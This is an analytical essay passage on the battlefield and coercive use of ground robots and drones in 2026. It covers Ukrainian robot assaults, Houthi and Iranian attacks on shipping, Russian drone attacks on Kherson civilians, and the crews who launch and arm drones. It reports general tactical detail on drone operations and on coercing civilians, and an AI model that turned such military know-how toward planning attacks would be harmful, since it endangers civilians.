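On 13 April 2026 President Zelensky said that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said that the occupiers had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. He gave no date or place for the assault and did not say how many machines took part or which models they were. He named seven models of ground robot, but only as examples of those that had together carried out 22,000 missions in three months.

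404 Media suggests that Zelensky might have meant the Khartiia operation, but the Russians there died or fled, and nobody reported a surrender. The July 2025 operation fits his description better, and the 3rd Assault Brigade had also called it the first successful assault by unmanned platforms alone. If Zelensky was describing that operation nine months later, infantry did occupy the position afterwards. If he meant a newer operation, it was not the first by the brigade's account, and nobody has said publicly who holds the ground now.

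Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, told The Moscow Times that the operation was "probably the capture of a small, secondary position" (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). He still thought it might mark a significant shift, because the next position could be larger.

### Larger robot attacks later in 2026

The later attacks were larger, though not all of them worked. In May, Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade used three ground robots in a local assault. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, which calls the attack successful.

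*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a defensive use. Five Russians had slipped through the line and were hiding in buildings north of Dobropillia. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, with no Ukrainian soldiers nearby. The robots retook the buildings only in the sense that no living enemy remained inside. In July, Ukraine also dropped an armed robot onto the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, but the outcome is unclear.

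On 2 October, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reported the biggest claim, that Ukraine had captured more than 250 Russians in the Donbas after dropping robots behind Russian lines and sending in "Trojan" armoured personnel carriers loaded with explosives. The operation may have been part of an offensive near Lyman in September and October, in which the Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres, according to 24 Kanal. The corps uses heavy drones to set ground robots down more than 10 kilometres behind the enemy's forward positions, where they can threaten soldiers from an unguarded direction.

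If the figure is right, one operation captured 250 people, more than twice as many as surrendered to unmanned systems in the whole previous winter. But the figure comes from Kyiv, and it is unclear how many surrendered to machines and how many to soldiers who arrived with or after the machines.

In early November the same corps attacked Russian positions near Lyman with 28 ground robots and no infantry. Most of the details come from Russian Telegram channels, which Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* summarises. Eighteen robots each carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were meant to explode.

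The Russians said they repelled the attack, and 24 Kanal reports that they did so mainly with FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) agrees that the Russian drones won but expects Ukraine to try again because it is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

The attack also shows how the lack of hands limits robots in an assault. The AT4 is a single-use launcher, so the 18 robots could fire 36 rockets between them before people had to fit new launchers. An infantryman can pick up another launcher or take ammunition from a wounded comrade.

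### RAND's objections

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary published days after Zelensky's announcement, argues that ground robots will mostly support infantry for the foreseeable future. None of the three reasons it gives is that robots lack hands.

Most ground robots use wheels or tracks, which are simple and cheap but can't get past some obstacles that infantry can climb, jump or wade through. One Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, because of Russian drones as well as rough ground. At that rate, an attack that needs five robots at the objective has to start with about 25. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a robot that moves at walking pace and often gets stuck in mud. Its operator sees only the view from its front camera and has no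 warning of a drone above.

**Control links.** Jamming, terrain and broken cables can cut a ground robot's control link, as they can an aircraft's. Starlink has made the problem less severe for Ukraine. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that Starlink had made operations like the one near Dobropillia possible, but that Russia was working with China on ways to block it. The speed limit that grounded some Ukrainian drones in October would not affect a robot moving at walking pace, but a complete loss of service would stop it unless it had another link.

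**Autonomy.** RAND points out that driving a taxi through London is already very hard for software, and that a battlefield has no road markings. If the computing were moved off the robot to save money, the robot would again need a communications link. Tollast thinks Ukraine will probably solve this, but Noone notes that even the latest machine vision works poorly on churned-up ground.

RAND wrote before the autumn offensive, and robots dropped 10 kilometres behind the front have avoided the worst of the terrain on the way in. But the November defeat is close to what RAND would have predicted. Khartiia itself has been turning assault robots into supply carriers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Khartiia Corps converts assault robots into frontline supply carriers*.

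Even without these obstacles, robots would struggle to clear a position. Reuters visited NC13, the Third Army Corps' ground-robot assault unit, and reported in *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in The Jerusalem Post, that the robots could not clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. They can collapse the building instead, which is often enough if an army only wants the defenders gone, but doesn't help if it wants to take the building intact or the people inside alive.

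### Twelve soldiers for ten kilometres

Machines have replaced more people in holding ground than in taking it. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian soldiers were holding 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is no more than about one soldier for every 400 to 800 metres, often among trees and ruins where nobody could see that far. Drones, sensors, mines and artillery directed by drone crews do most of the work of watching the front and stopping attackers.

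A robot can occasionally hold a position in place of soldiers. The Lowy Institute cites a report that one ground robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. Somebody must have supplied it with batteries and ammunition, but no soldier had to stay there.

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now performs only 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. His corps aimed to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. The head of NC13 said that robots had taken the place of some 6,000 infantrymen during the autumn offensive. He seems to have counted mainly soldiers who would otherwise have carried supplies and casualties, so the figure is weak evidence of how many fighters a robot can replace.

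Ukraine's line is thin partly because of technology and partly because Ukraine had no more infantry to send. Livingstone found that frontline units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised soldiers, and some had 30 percent. The figure of twelve also counts only the people in forward positions, and leaves out the drone crews, gunners and mechanics behind them.

Infantry can slip through the gaps in a line this thin. Russian soldiers entered the city of Kupiansk in August 2025 and had lasting positions there by mid-September, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 13, 2025* (2025). In Lyman the following January, a Ukrainian brigade commander went in person, with his deputy chief of staff and a platoon commander, to deal with a group of infiltrators. Militarnyi reports that drones helped coordinate the attack, but that the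 Russians surrendered only after a firefight with the officers. Khartiia, the brigade that had attacked a forest position with robots, also needed people in Kupiansk, where it sent soldiers to storm the city hall, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Khartiia Brigade kills 70 Russian soldiers in failed assaults*.

Machines have therefore replaced many of the soldiers who used to watch open ground and shoot at anyone who crossed it, but few of those who deal with enemies who are already indoors.

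### An empty front and an inhabited city

Few civilians remain along much of the front. The German broadcaster DW reports that Khartiia's battalion commander sees deserted villages, burnt-out cars and long-unharvested maize on his monitors north of Kharkiv. Drone crews there can treat almost anyone who moves as a possible enemy without finding out who the person is, and nobody has to feed people or settle their disputes.

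Holding an occupied city takes far more people. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst James Quinlivan compared past operations by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 residents. Ordinary policing in the United States took two to three. Britain used about 20 against the insurgency in Malaya and a similar number in Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps adopted 20 to 25 as a guideline in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual.

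At 20 troops and police per 1,000 residents, occupying a hostile city of one million people would take 20,000. If all of Ukraine's front, which is about 1,200 kilometres long, were held as thinly as the sectors Livingstone describes, 1,440 to 2,880 soldiers would be in forward positions at any one time. The city would need roughly 7 to 14 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference because only the occupation figure includes support troops, but the difference would probably remain large.

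The ratio is only a rule of thumb. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared 171 counterinsurgency campaigns and found no support for 20 per 1,000 as a threshold for success. The ratio also comes from forces without drones, and cameras could take over some patrols and guard posts. But if machines did half of the work, the city would still need 10,000 people, and much of the remaining work would require hands, such as searching homes, making arrests and treating the injured.

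Threats might make up for some of a drone's lack of hands, but only when the operator can tell whether people have obeyed. The operator can see whether a surrendering soldier has dropped his rifle and lain down. An occupier could enforce a curfew in much the same way, because anyone out on the street is visible from the air. But in a city, most disobedience takes place behind walls. Residents ordered to hand over every weapon in an apartment block may bring out three rifles and keep a fourth under the floor. The operator has no way of knowing this, and killing the residents will not reveal where the rifle is.

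Occupiers have usually recruited local police, officials and informers, who can search a flat and often know the family living in it. This reduces the number of foreign soldiers an occupation needs, but the occupier then relies on people who may warn their neighbours before a search.

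## Using drone strikes to change what governments and civilians do

Drone strikes might change behaviour on a large scale even where drones cannot control people at close range. Searching a city takes people who can open doors, but a coercer can sometimes check from outside whether its demands have been met. Drone cameras can show whether ships are staying out of a strait or families have abandoned a village, and anyone can tell when a government ends a war.

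### What a threat needs in order to work

A coercive threat needs the clear demand and the prospect of relief that Schelling described. The coercer must also be able to do harm, and the target must believe that the harm will follow if it refuses. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) calls the prospect of relief "coercive assurance" and argues that scholars and governments have neglected it.

Using drone strikes to influence governments and civilians doesn't require a dexterous weapon. A drone can do harm by flying into something. The attacking government can state its demand in a speech, and whether anyone believes its threats and promises depends largely on its past behavior.

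A simple model shows how the requirements fit together. Suppose complying would cost the target *C* and the threatened harm would cost it *H*. The target expects the harm with probability *p* if it refuses and with probability *q* if it complies. It does better to comply when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

If a government expects a 90 percent chance of being bombed if it refuses a demand and a 70 percent chance if it gives in, giving in lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points. More drones may raise the chance of bombing after a refusal, but Pauly argues that the same show of strength also tends to raise the chance of bombing after the government gives in, because a stronger attacker has less reason to stop. Giving in may also fail to prevent bombing when the attacker uses the same threat to back several demands, or when a second attacker has promised nothing.

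Two of Pauly's cases show why targets worry that they will be punished even if they comply. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions on Iraq would stay whatever he did, so he saw little point in admitting weapons inspectors. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after Britain and the United States worked hard to reassure him, but eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him.

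Threats often fail even when the coercer has plenty of soldiers. Pauly cites three estimates of how often American threats have worked: 18, 29 and 31 percent. Biddle cites a review of five studies that put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent. The United States could have sent an army after many of its threats failed, so a lack of soldiers cannot explain most of these failures.

### Pape's case for denial

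The best-known study of coercion from the air is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape. It covers strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, and looks closely at the bombing of Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) puts the total at 40 cases. For each case, Pape asked whether the target had accepted the attacker's demands and how much the bombing had contributed.

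Pape counted a campaign as successful coercion only if the target gave in while it could still resist, as Mendes (2019) explains. By this standard, the bombing of Germany failed, because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin.

Pape found that denial worked far more often than punishment, which rarely if ever succeeded. Killing leaders seldom produced concessions either. Governments in a serious war badly want to win, and they can usually make their people bear the suffering and use the police to prevent a rebellion. But a government has less reason to accept more suffering once it no longer expects to win.

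Pape compares two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. The first, from 1965 to 1968, failed to stop the insurgency in the South. Similar bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet it helped get the North to negotiate. By then the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which depended on massed troops and supplies that aircraft could destroy.

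Pape concluded that aircraft are most effective for coercion when used with ground troops. If enemy soldiers mass to stop the troops, aircraft can bomb them, and if they scatter to avoid the bombs, the troops can defeat them group by group. Successful denial usually takes almost as much time and money as winning the war outright.

*‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) reviews the main objections. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel, complained that Pape concentrated on armies and territory, although many conflicts are about other things. Barry Watts thought Pape left too little room for chance. Venable and Lukasik add that Pape's categories overlap. Bombing a power station, for example, can shut down air defences and leave civilians without heating.

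Kosovo is the most difficult case for Pape. In 1999 NATO's attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo did not stop them from expelling Kosovo Albanians. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, became more willing to negotiate after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, so punishment appears to have worked. Pape instead credits the threat of invasion, for which NATO had placed more than 35,000 troops on Kosovo's borders. Both pressures were growing before Milošević gave in, so the case cannot settle whether punishment persuaded him.

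Pape's evidence is strongest for cases where a government is told to give up something it is fighting for. It is much weaker evidence of how a shipping company or a family would respond, because either may be able to avoid the harm by accepting a loss it can bear.

### Zegart's case for cheap threats

Many theorists of coercion think a threat is more convincing if it is expensive to make. Suppose half the governments that might make a threat would carry it out, and the rest would be bluffing. If a threat requires a costly deployment of troops, all the serious governments might make it but only a fifth of the bluffers, so 83 percent of threats would be genuine. If threats cost nothing, every bluffer can make one, and the figure falls to 50 percent. By this reasoning, threats to use drones should be unconvincing, because drones risk no pilots and little money.

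The political scientist Amy Zegart disagreed in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), which develops an idea from her 2014 essay on deterrence. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she argued that a country can keep using drones through a long war, that drones can punish chosen targets with great certainty, and that they cost the attacker far less than they cost the victim. Even a half-hearted government's threats may therefore be believable, because it can afford to carry them out.

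Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers taking courses at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Their answers suggested that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume, and that drones can show resolve in other ways. The officers' experience makes them better subjects than students, but they were judging hypothetical situations. They were also not a random sample of the world's officers, let alone of the politicians who decide whether to give in.

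Zegart focused mainly on advanced drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, and on countries with drones threatening countries without them. She also sat on the board of Kratos, which makes such aircraft. In the wars of the 2020s, both sides usually have drones, so the target can often retaliate cheaply too. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, stresses the limits of drones against insurgents, whom the attacker must identify without harming civilians.

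Cheap drones may also weaken assurance. Scholars often assume that an attacker will stop once it gets its way, since further attacks would waste money and lives. If the attacks require little of either, the victim has less reason to expect them to stop. In the model above, cheap drones raise *p* but may also raise *q*.

### Ukrainian strikes on Russian fuel

Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with long-range drones, and occasionally cruise missiles, since early 2024. Its broad demand is that Russia end the war. The strikes are also a form of denial because they make fuel scarcer for the Russian army. In September 2025, President Zelensky called the fires at refineries and oil depots the fastest-working sanctions on Russia.

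Reuters calculated in August 2025 that drone attacks on ten refineries had disrupted at least 17 percent of Russia's refining capacity, or 1.1 million barrels a day. Russia restricted petrol exports, and drivers queued for fuel in several regions.

The shortage is smaller than the lost capacity, however, because refineries can repair units or use spare ones. Russia also normally exports much of its diesel, so it can cut exports before its army runs short. It has less petrol to spare, which helps explain why the strikes affected civilian drivers first.

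Russia responded by banning exports, moving air defences and repairing refineries, but it did not end the war and was still sending drones to Kyiv in December 2026. This fits Pape's argument that governments will let their people suffer a good deal for a war they want to win. It also fits Zegart's point about endurance, since Ukraine kept up the campaign for years with drones that cost a tiny fraction as much as the plants they damaged.

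A narrower demand, for a halt to strikes on energy sites, made more progress. In March 2025, under American pressure, Russia and Ukraine each agreed to stop such strikes for 30 days, but each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Ukraine's drones had given Russia something to gain from such a deal, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of American diplomacy.

### Houthi attacks in the Red Sea

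In November 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. They said they would target vessels linked to Israel until it ended its campaign in Gaza and let in more aid. They later added American and British ships to their targets, but many of the ships they hit had little or no connection with any of the three countries.

By the end of 2024 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed at least four sailors. Drones did only part of the damage. The *Rubymar* sank after a missile strike, and the *Tutor* sank after a sea drone rammed it. A missile killed three sailors aboard the *True Confidence*.

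Many shipping companies quickly responded by sending their vessels around southern Africa, which typically added ten days or more to the journey. The International Monetary Fund found that trade through the Suez Canal in the first two months of 2024 was down by half from a year earlier.

Israel did not end its campaign in response, and there is little sign that the shipping losses caused the Gaza ceasefires of January and October 2025. The Houthis coerced hundreds of companies, which could comply by rerouting their ships, but they did not get Israel to change its policy.

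The Houthis also could not easily undo the attacks' effect on shipping. They did not attack merchant ships for months after the January ceasefire, but most large container lines stayed away. The companies had reason to doubt Houthi assurances, because in March 2024 a missile had hit a Chinese-owned tanker even though the Houthis had reportedly promised Chinese ships safe passage.

The United States also tried coercion, striking more than 1,000 Houthi targets from March to May 2025 with crewed aircraft as well as missiles and drones. The Houthis then agreed to stop attacking American ships, and the United States agreed to stop bombing. Each side said the other had backed down. The Houthis kept firing at Israel, and in July they sank two more merchant ships.

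The Houthis could not seize a ship with drones alone and had to send people aboard. In November 2023 armed men landed on the *Galaxy Leader* by helicopter, took it to Yemen and held its 25 crew members for 14 months. In August 2024 Houthi fighters also boarded the abandoned tanker *Sounion* and set explosives on its deck.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Steckler, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The published total does not separate drone strikes from strikes by missiles and crewed aircraft, so it is evidence about bombing in general rather than drones.

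In *A security dilemma made worse*, Kelanic (2026) judged in August that the war had achieved none of four American aims: ending Iran's nuclear programme, cutting off its support for militias abroad, destroying its missile forces and bringing down its government. She writes for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, but Iran's government had plainly survived and the country was still launching missiles. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* similarly concludes that escalation raised American costs without making Iran comply.

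The campaign failed as coercion partly because it sought the Iranian government's downfall. A government can gain nothing by agreeing to that, so in the model *C* is close to everything it has. Iran also had little reason to expect that concessions would bring relief. The attack began during nuclear negotiations in which, Kelanic writes, Iran seemed willing to give up important parts of its programme, including its most highly enriched uranium. And Israel could have kept attacking after any deal with Washington.

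Bombing can still achieve some things by brute force, without Iran's consent, for as long as the damage lasts. The Pentagon estimated that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 set the programme back by up to two years. In March 2026, American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran had not rebuilt the sites.

Iran retaliated against targets in at least 13 countries. Its weapons included ballistic missiles, Shahed drones and explosive quadcopters, according to Burke. Kelanic reports at least 18 American service members killed and more than 600 wounded. It is unclear how many of these casualties drones caused. In the first four days, the United States and its allies fired more Patriot interceptors than Ukraine had received in four years.

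The United States accepted a ceasefire on 8 April but began a naval blockade of Iran five days later. Iran's retaliation had made the war expensive but had not persuaded the United States to leave Iran alone.

### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran had more success against merchant ships. About a fifth of the world's oil supply, roughly 20 million barrels a day, used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iranian forces hit at least 22 merchant ships in the region during the first phase of the war, and traffic through the strait almost stopped. Around 138 ships a day had crossed before the war, or about 5,200 in 38 days, so the ships hit amounted to only about 0.4 percent of normal traffic.

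Shipowners may stay away even when they don't expect an attack, because they have to consider the crew, the cargo and the price of insurance, and they can wait. Even if Iran has only a few weapons left, they threaten every ship in the strait. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The War Is Turning Iran Into a Major World Power* (2026), Pape said that destroying 50 or 70 percent of Iran's drones would not reopen the strait, because a small number of drones and mines could still threaten ships.

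Pape described a selective blockade with a fairly clear demand and assurance. Ships whose governments cooperated with Iran could pass, while other ships risked attack. Several Indian tankers got through, as did a French one around the time President Emmanuel Macron said France would not join a military effort to reopen the strait. The timing suggests that the blockade may have influenced Macron, but he had other reasons to stay out of the war.

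Harm that is far too little to win a large concession can be enough to win a small one, and a government gives up much less by staying out of someone else's war than by surrendering in its own. Pape's finding that punishment seldom works is therefore consistent with his view that Iran gained so much power by threatening economic pain.

The closure also gave Iran something to trade. On 17 June President Trump signed an agreement to end the blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and unfreeze Iranian assets. In return, Iran would reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks. Kelanic reports that the deal collapsed about three weeks later. In August, *Iran's Strategy for the U.S. Midterms* (Pape, 2026) described Iran as moving from trying to survive to seeking leverage, and as aiming next to put pressure on Trump's presidency.

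By autumn the United States and its partners had found ways around the closure. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) describes small tankers that turned off their tracking systems, crossed close to Oman, and transferred their oil to larger ships on the other side. Iran responded with more attacks. The National's *Strait of Hormuz attacks surge as Iran steps up campaign* (2026) reports attacks on at least 12 tankers in one week in October. A British maritime monitoring centre recorded 31 attacks that month, compared with 53 in the previous seven months combined.

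EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported in early December that only about eight ships a day were crossing the Strait of Hormuz with their tracking systems on. It also cited an estimate that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through, about half the prewar flow, so many ships must have been crossing with their tracking systems off.

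This makes the danger hard to judge. The site cites a count of 33 strikes on merchant ships in November. If all 33 hit ships making the crossing, and only the visible ships crossed, the risk was about 13 percent per crossing. If traffic was instead half its prewar level, the risk was about 1.6 percent. Shipowners might well accept the lower risk for a high enough fee, but few would accept the higher one.

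No one can say how much of the effect came from drones. Reports from ships often mention only an "unknown projectile", and Iran has also used missiles, threatened to use mines and seized at least five foreign ships. Two container ships seized in April still had small crews aboard in December to look after them, so even captured ships needed human labour.

The Iran war supports Zegart's argument about endurance better than her argument about getting results. The United States kept fighting after losing 69 drones, a count from Stephen N R's *Hormuz turns into war zone* (2026). Losing 69 crewed aircraft would have been much harder to bear politically. But Iran could keep fighting too, so neither side had to give in. In December, after nine months of war with two much stronger air forces, Iran was still attacking ships and the American blockade was still in place.

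### Driving civilians out of Kherson

Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022, but Russian forces stayed just across the Dnipro River, within easy range of small drones. Since mid-2024, Russian drone crews have attacked pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses and ambulances on the Ukrainian side and dropped small mines on roads.

A UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine investigated these attacks in 2025. In May it reported almost 150 civilian deaths since July 2024. By October it had found similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, through Kherson and two neighbouring regions. They had killed more than 200 civilians and injured about 2,000. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer.

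Russia made no formal demand, but channels on the messaging service Telegram published videos of the attacks and told residents to leave. Thousands left, and some settlements were almost empty by the time of the October report. Many of those who stayed were old, ill or too poor to move.

Drones were only one reason Kherson's population fell from around 280,000 before the war to some 60,000 to 70,000 by 2025. Many residents left during the Russian occupation, after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023, or because of shelling. Russia also bombed the city from aircraft. The commission's evidence that drones drove people out comes largely from interviews with residents and from the pattern of attacks. Drone crews followed individuals on live video, so the attacks are hard to explain as mistakes. They also hit ambulances and fire engines, which made the city dangerous even for people who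 seldom went outside.

This was probably the most effective punishment of all the cases, because a family could escape the danger without trusting Russia. Once the family had moved beyond the drones' range, *q* fell close to zero for small drones. Leaving was still hard and dangerous, since drones also attacked vehicles on the way out. But driving people out of Kherson had not gained Russia the city, which Ukraine still held when the commission reported in October 2025.

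### What strikes can and cannot enforce

The cases suggest that a demand is easier to enforce if many people or companies can comply separately without giving up more than they can bear, and if the attacker can see whether they have complied.

| Demand | What complying takes | Can a drone check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Moving out of range | Usually | Civilians in Kherson |
| Stay away | Choosing another route or waiting | Usually, though ships can hide their identity | Merchant ships in the Red Sea and at Hormuz |
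| Stop attacking | Holding fire for as long as the deal lasts | Yes, when the attacks resume | The American–Houthi deal of May 2025 |
| Give up a major war aim | A government's decision to accept defeat | Partly | Russia, Israel and Iran did not comply |
| Give up or account for something hidden | Access, honest records and repeated inspections | No | Iran's uranium |

The easiest demands for drones to enforce are to leave or stay away. The target only has to move or do nothing, and distance makes those who comply safer, so they rely less on the attacker's promise not to strike. The Russian fleet's retreat from the western Black Sea is an example. However, the attacker must maintain the threat, and people adapt, as the tankers at Hormuz did by crossing unseen.

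Making a target stop something it is already doing is harder because the target can start again. The demand works best as part of a trade in which each side can quickly resume its attacks if the other cheats. The Houthis and the United States managed such a trade over attacks on American ships, but the energy truce between Russia and Ukraine broke down. Surrendering soldiers also stop fighting under threat, but their captors can soon take them into custody, whereas a government that agrees to stop keeps its weapons.

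When a demand requires continuing cooperation, the target has many chances to delay, cheat or do the job badly. Iran's uranium is one example. International inspectors made 493 visits to Iranian nuclear sites in 2024, according to Kelanic. Iran suspended its cooperation after the strikes of June 2025, and a year later the outside world knew much less about where the uranium was. More strikes could bury a tunnel's entrances or kill anyone who approached it, but counting the uranium inside would still take people whom Iran allowed in, or soldiers who could hold the site during the count.

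## The people who launch, arm, repair and supply drones

Unlike counting uranium in a tunnel, a drone strike needs no hands at the target, but it takes many hands to carry, check, charge and arm the drone before it can take off. This work is support labour, which means all the human work a drone force needs apart from choosing targets and steering.

### One FPV drone from delivery to launch

The table follows a single FPV drone through a typical Ukrainian unit. In a small crew, one person does several of these jobs.

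| Job | Who usually does it | What the hands do |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Drivers, ground robots, soldiers on foot | Lift and carry boxes, often in the dark |
| Inspection | Engineers behind the front | Fit propellers and look for damaged parts |
| Radio and software setup | Technician or pilot | Type, and sometimes swap a radio or antenna |
| Charging | Technician | Plug in and unplug batteries |
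| Arming | Explosives engineer | Attach and connect the munition |
| Launch | Explosives engineer or technician | Carry the drone into the open and set it down |
| Piloting | Pilot | Move two sticks |
| Observation | Navigator and a reconnaissance crew | Very little |
| Repair | Technician, workshop or pilot | Replace parts and solder wires |

Software is taking over piloting and observation, the two jobs that involve the least handling.

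Drones need inspection because many arrive with faults. A quarter of those that reached Jajcay's team could not take off. Engineers of the International Legion for the Defence of Ukraine, a unit of foreign volunteers, fly each drone on a training ground before sending it to the front. Sometimes a propeller turns the wrong way and the drone flips over, which would be far more dangerous with a munition on board.

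Crews have to keep changing their drones' radio setup because the enemy keeps changing which frequencies it jams. In 2023 most drones used two main frequency bands, but by 2025 they were spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. An analyst in Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, looks for gaps in Russian jamming and tells pilots which frequencies still work, and someone then has to adjust the drones to match.

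Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, but RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that their crews were dealing with dozens of manufacturers' control systems. It adds that in April the defence ministry was about to send a prototype of a common control station for combat tests. A common standard would reduce the preparation crews do for every flight, without using robots.

Clumsy handling is most dangerous when someone is arming the drone. RSI Europe, which makes drones and trains crews, says the explosives engineer often has the most dangerous role in a fixed position, because the engineer has to leave cover to prepare the drone. The pilot can stay in a cellar. Molloy says crews should keep their antennas and ground station away from people, because the enemy can locate the signals. Someone therefore also has to go out to set up that equipment.

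The crew then needs more drones. StrategyPage's *Drone Operators and Losses* describes teams that keep dozens of drones in a bunker and can use dozens on a busy day. It calls resupply the most dangerous job, though it names no units. In both accounts, the danger comes from being outdoors, and arming and resupply are hard to do indoors.

### How many people it takes to fly one mission

In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), a section commander in Ukraine's 22nd Mechanised Brigade says the basic team of three is a pilot, a spotter and a technician. The 4th Heavy Mechanised Brigade also uses sections of three. RSI Europe's core team is a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer. The navigator leads the team and needs the most experience, because the pilot may not see the target until the navigator describes where it is.

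A drone that relays the radio signal needs its own pilot, who also manages its batteries. A mobile team needs a driver. Finding targets takes a separate reconnaissance crew of two or three. One FPV strike can therefore occupy five to seven people, not counting the coordinating officer or anyone in the workshop. RSI Europe sells training, so it has an interest in larger and more specialised teams, but the core team it describes is the same size as the two brigades'.

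Each strike takes fewer people when several strike teams share a reconnaissance crew. But RSI Europe argues that flying six FPV drones at once still takes six complete teams. Software can fly heavy bombers most of the way, however, and Mukhina describes one pilot handling five of them.

A good crew can fly several missions a day. According to the President of Ukraine's website, a strike crew under Andrii Mykhno hit more than 800 targets between July 2024 and March 2025, which is about three a day. At the 43 percent success rate of Jajcay's team, that would have taken about seven sorties a day. Mykhno was made a Hero of Ukraine, so his crew was not typical. A pilot in the 59th Brigade told Kyiv Post that he had flown at least 1,000 missions since joining its drone unit in 2023, or roughly one a day, counting leave and days of bad weather.

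Mykhno later commanded a company of 14 crews. In July 2025 he ordered his men to withdraw from a position under heavy fire and stayed behind to cover them from the air, where a Russian drone killed him. Molloy calls the operator the most valuable asset on the battlefield, and both armies hunt operators.

### Learning to fly and to repair

According to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, learning to fly a Mavic, a small Chinese camera drone, takes 39 days at the army's 239th training centre. The course takes 40 to 45 days for a Vampire heavy bomber and close to two months for an FPV drone. In the 4th Heavy Mechanised Brigade, a new pilot then flies beside veterans for about three months before handling most missions alone.

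The trainer from Typhoon gave a less optimistic estimate in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), saying it takes at least three months just to reach beginner level. The unit was short of pilots, especially motivated ones. He said an FPV pilot has to be something of an engineer, able to work out why a drone crashed and get it flying again without leaving the position. A pilot from the drone unit Rubak told Kyiv Post that a brilliant flyer who doesn't understand the electronics needs someone else to hand him a drone that is ready to fly.

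Guidance software therefore shortens only part of the training, because it does not teach anyone to find a broken wire.

Nobody has published a reliable total of trained pilots. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators in 2025* (2026) reports a defence ministry figure of just over 5,000 for 2025. That figure almost certainly leaves out many of the schools that brigades, charities and manufacturers run. The drone maker Skyfall says it has trained more than 20,000 operators since 2023, including experienced pilots switching to a new model. Drone commanders and pilots estimated that 25,000 to 40,000 pilots were flying for Ukraine in spring 2026. At 5,000 a year, training that many would take five to eight years, even if none of them died or left.

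### Launching long-range drones

A one-way attack drone is too heavy to take off from a soldier's hand or from flat ground. Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes a night with Ukraine's First Separate Centre of Unmanned Systems, whose drones can fly roughly 1,300 to 1,900 kilometres. Soldiers in body armour unloaded the drones from a truck in a farm field and hammered launch pads into the ground. One checked the flight plans on a laptop resting on a drone. Others revved a motorcycle engine connected by cable to the launch pad, to give the drone enough speed to take off.

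The team launched at least ten drones in about two hours and left at once because Russia looks for such teams. The commander said setting up used to take half a day. He compared the new pace to a Formula 1 pit stop, which is also fast because many trained people work on one machine.

Ukraine was launching about 7,000 long-range drones a month by March 2026, according to Molloy. If each team launched ten a night, that would take about 23 teams in the fields every night. Unlike the drones, the trucks, launchers and engines come back, and someone has to maintain them.

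### Who the 2.5 percent figure leaves out

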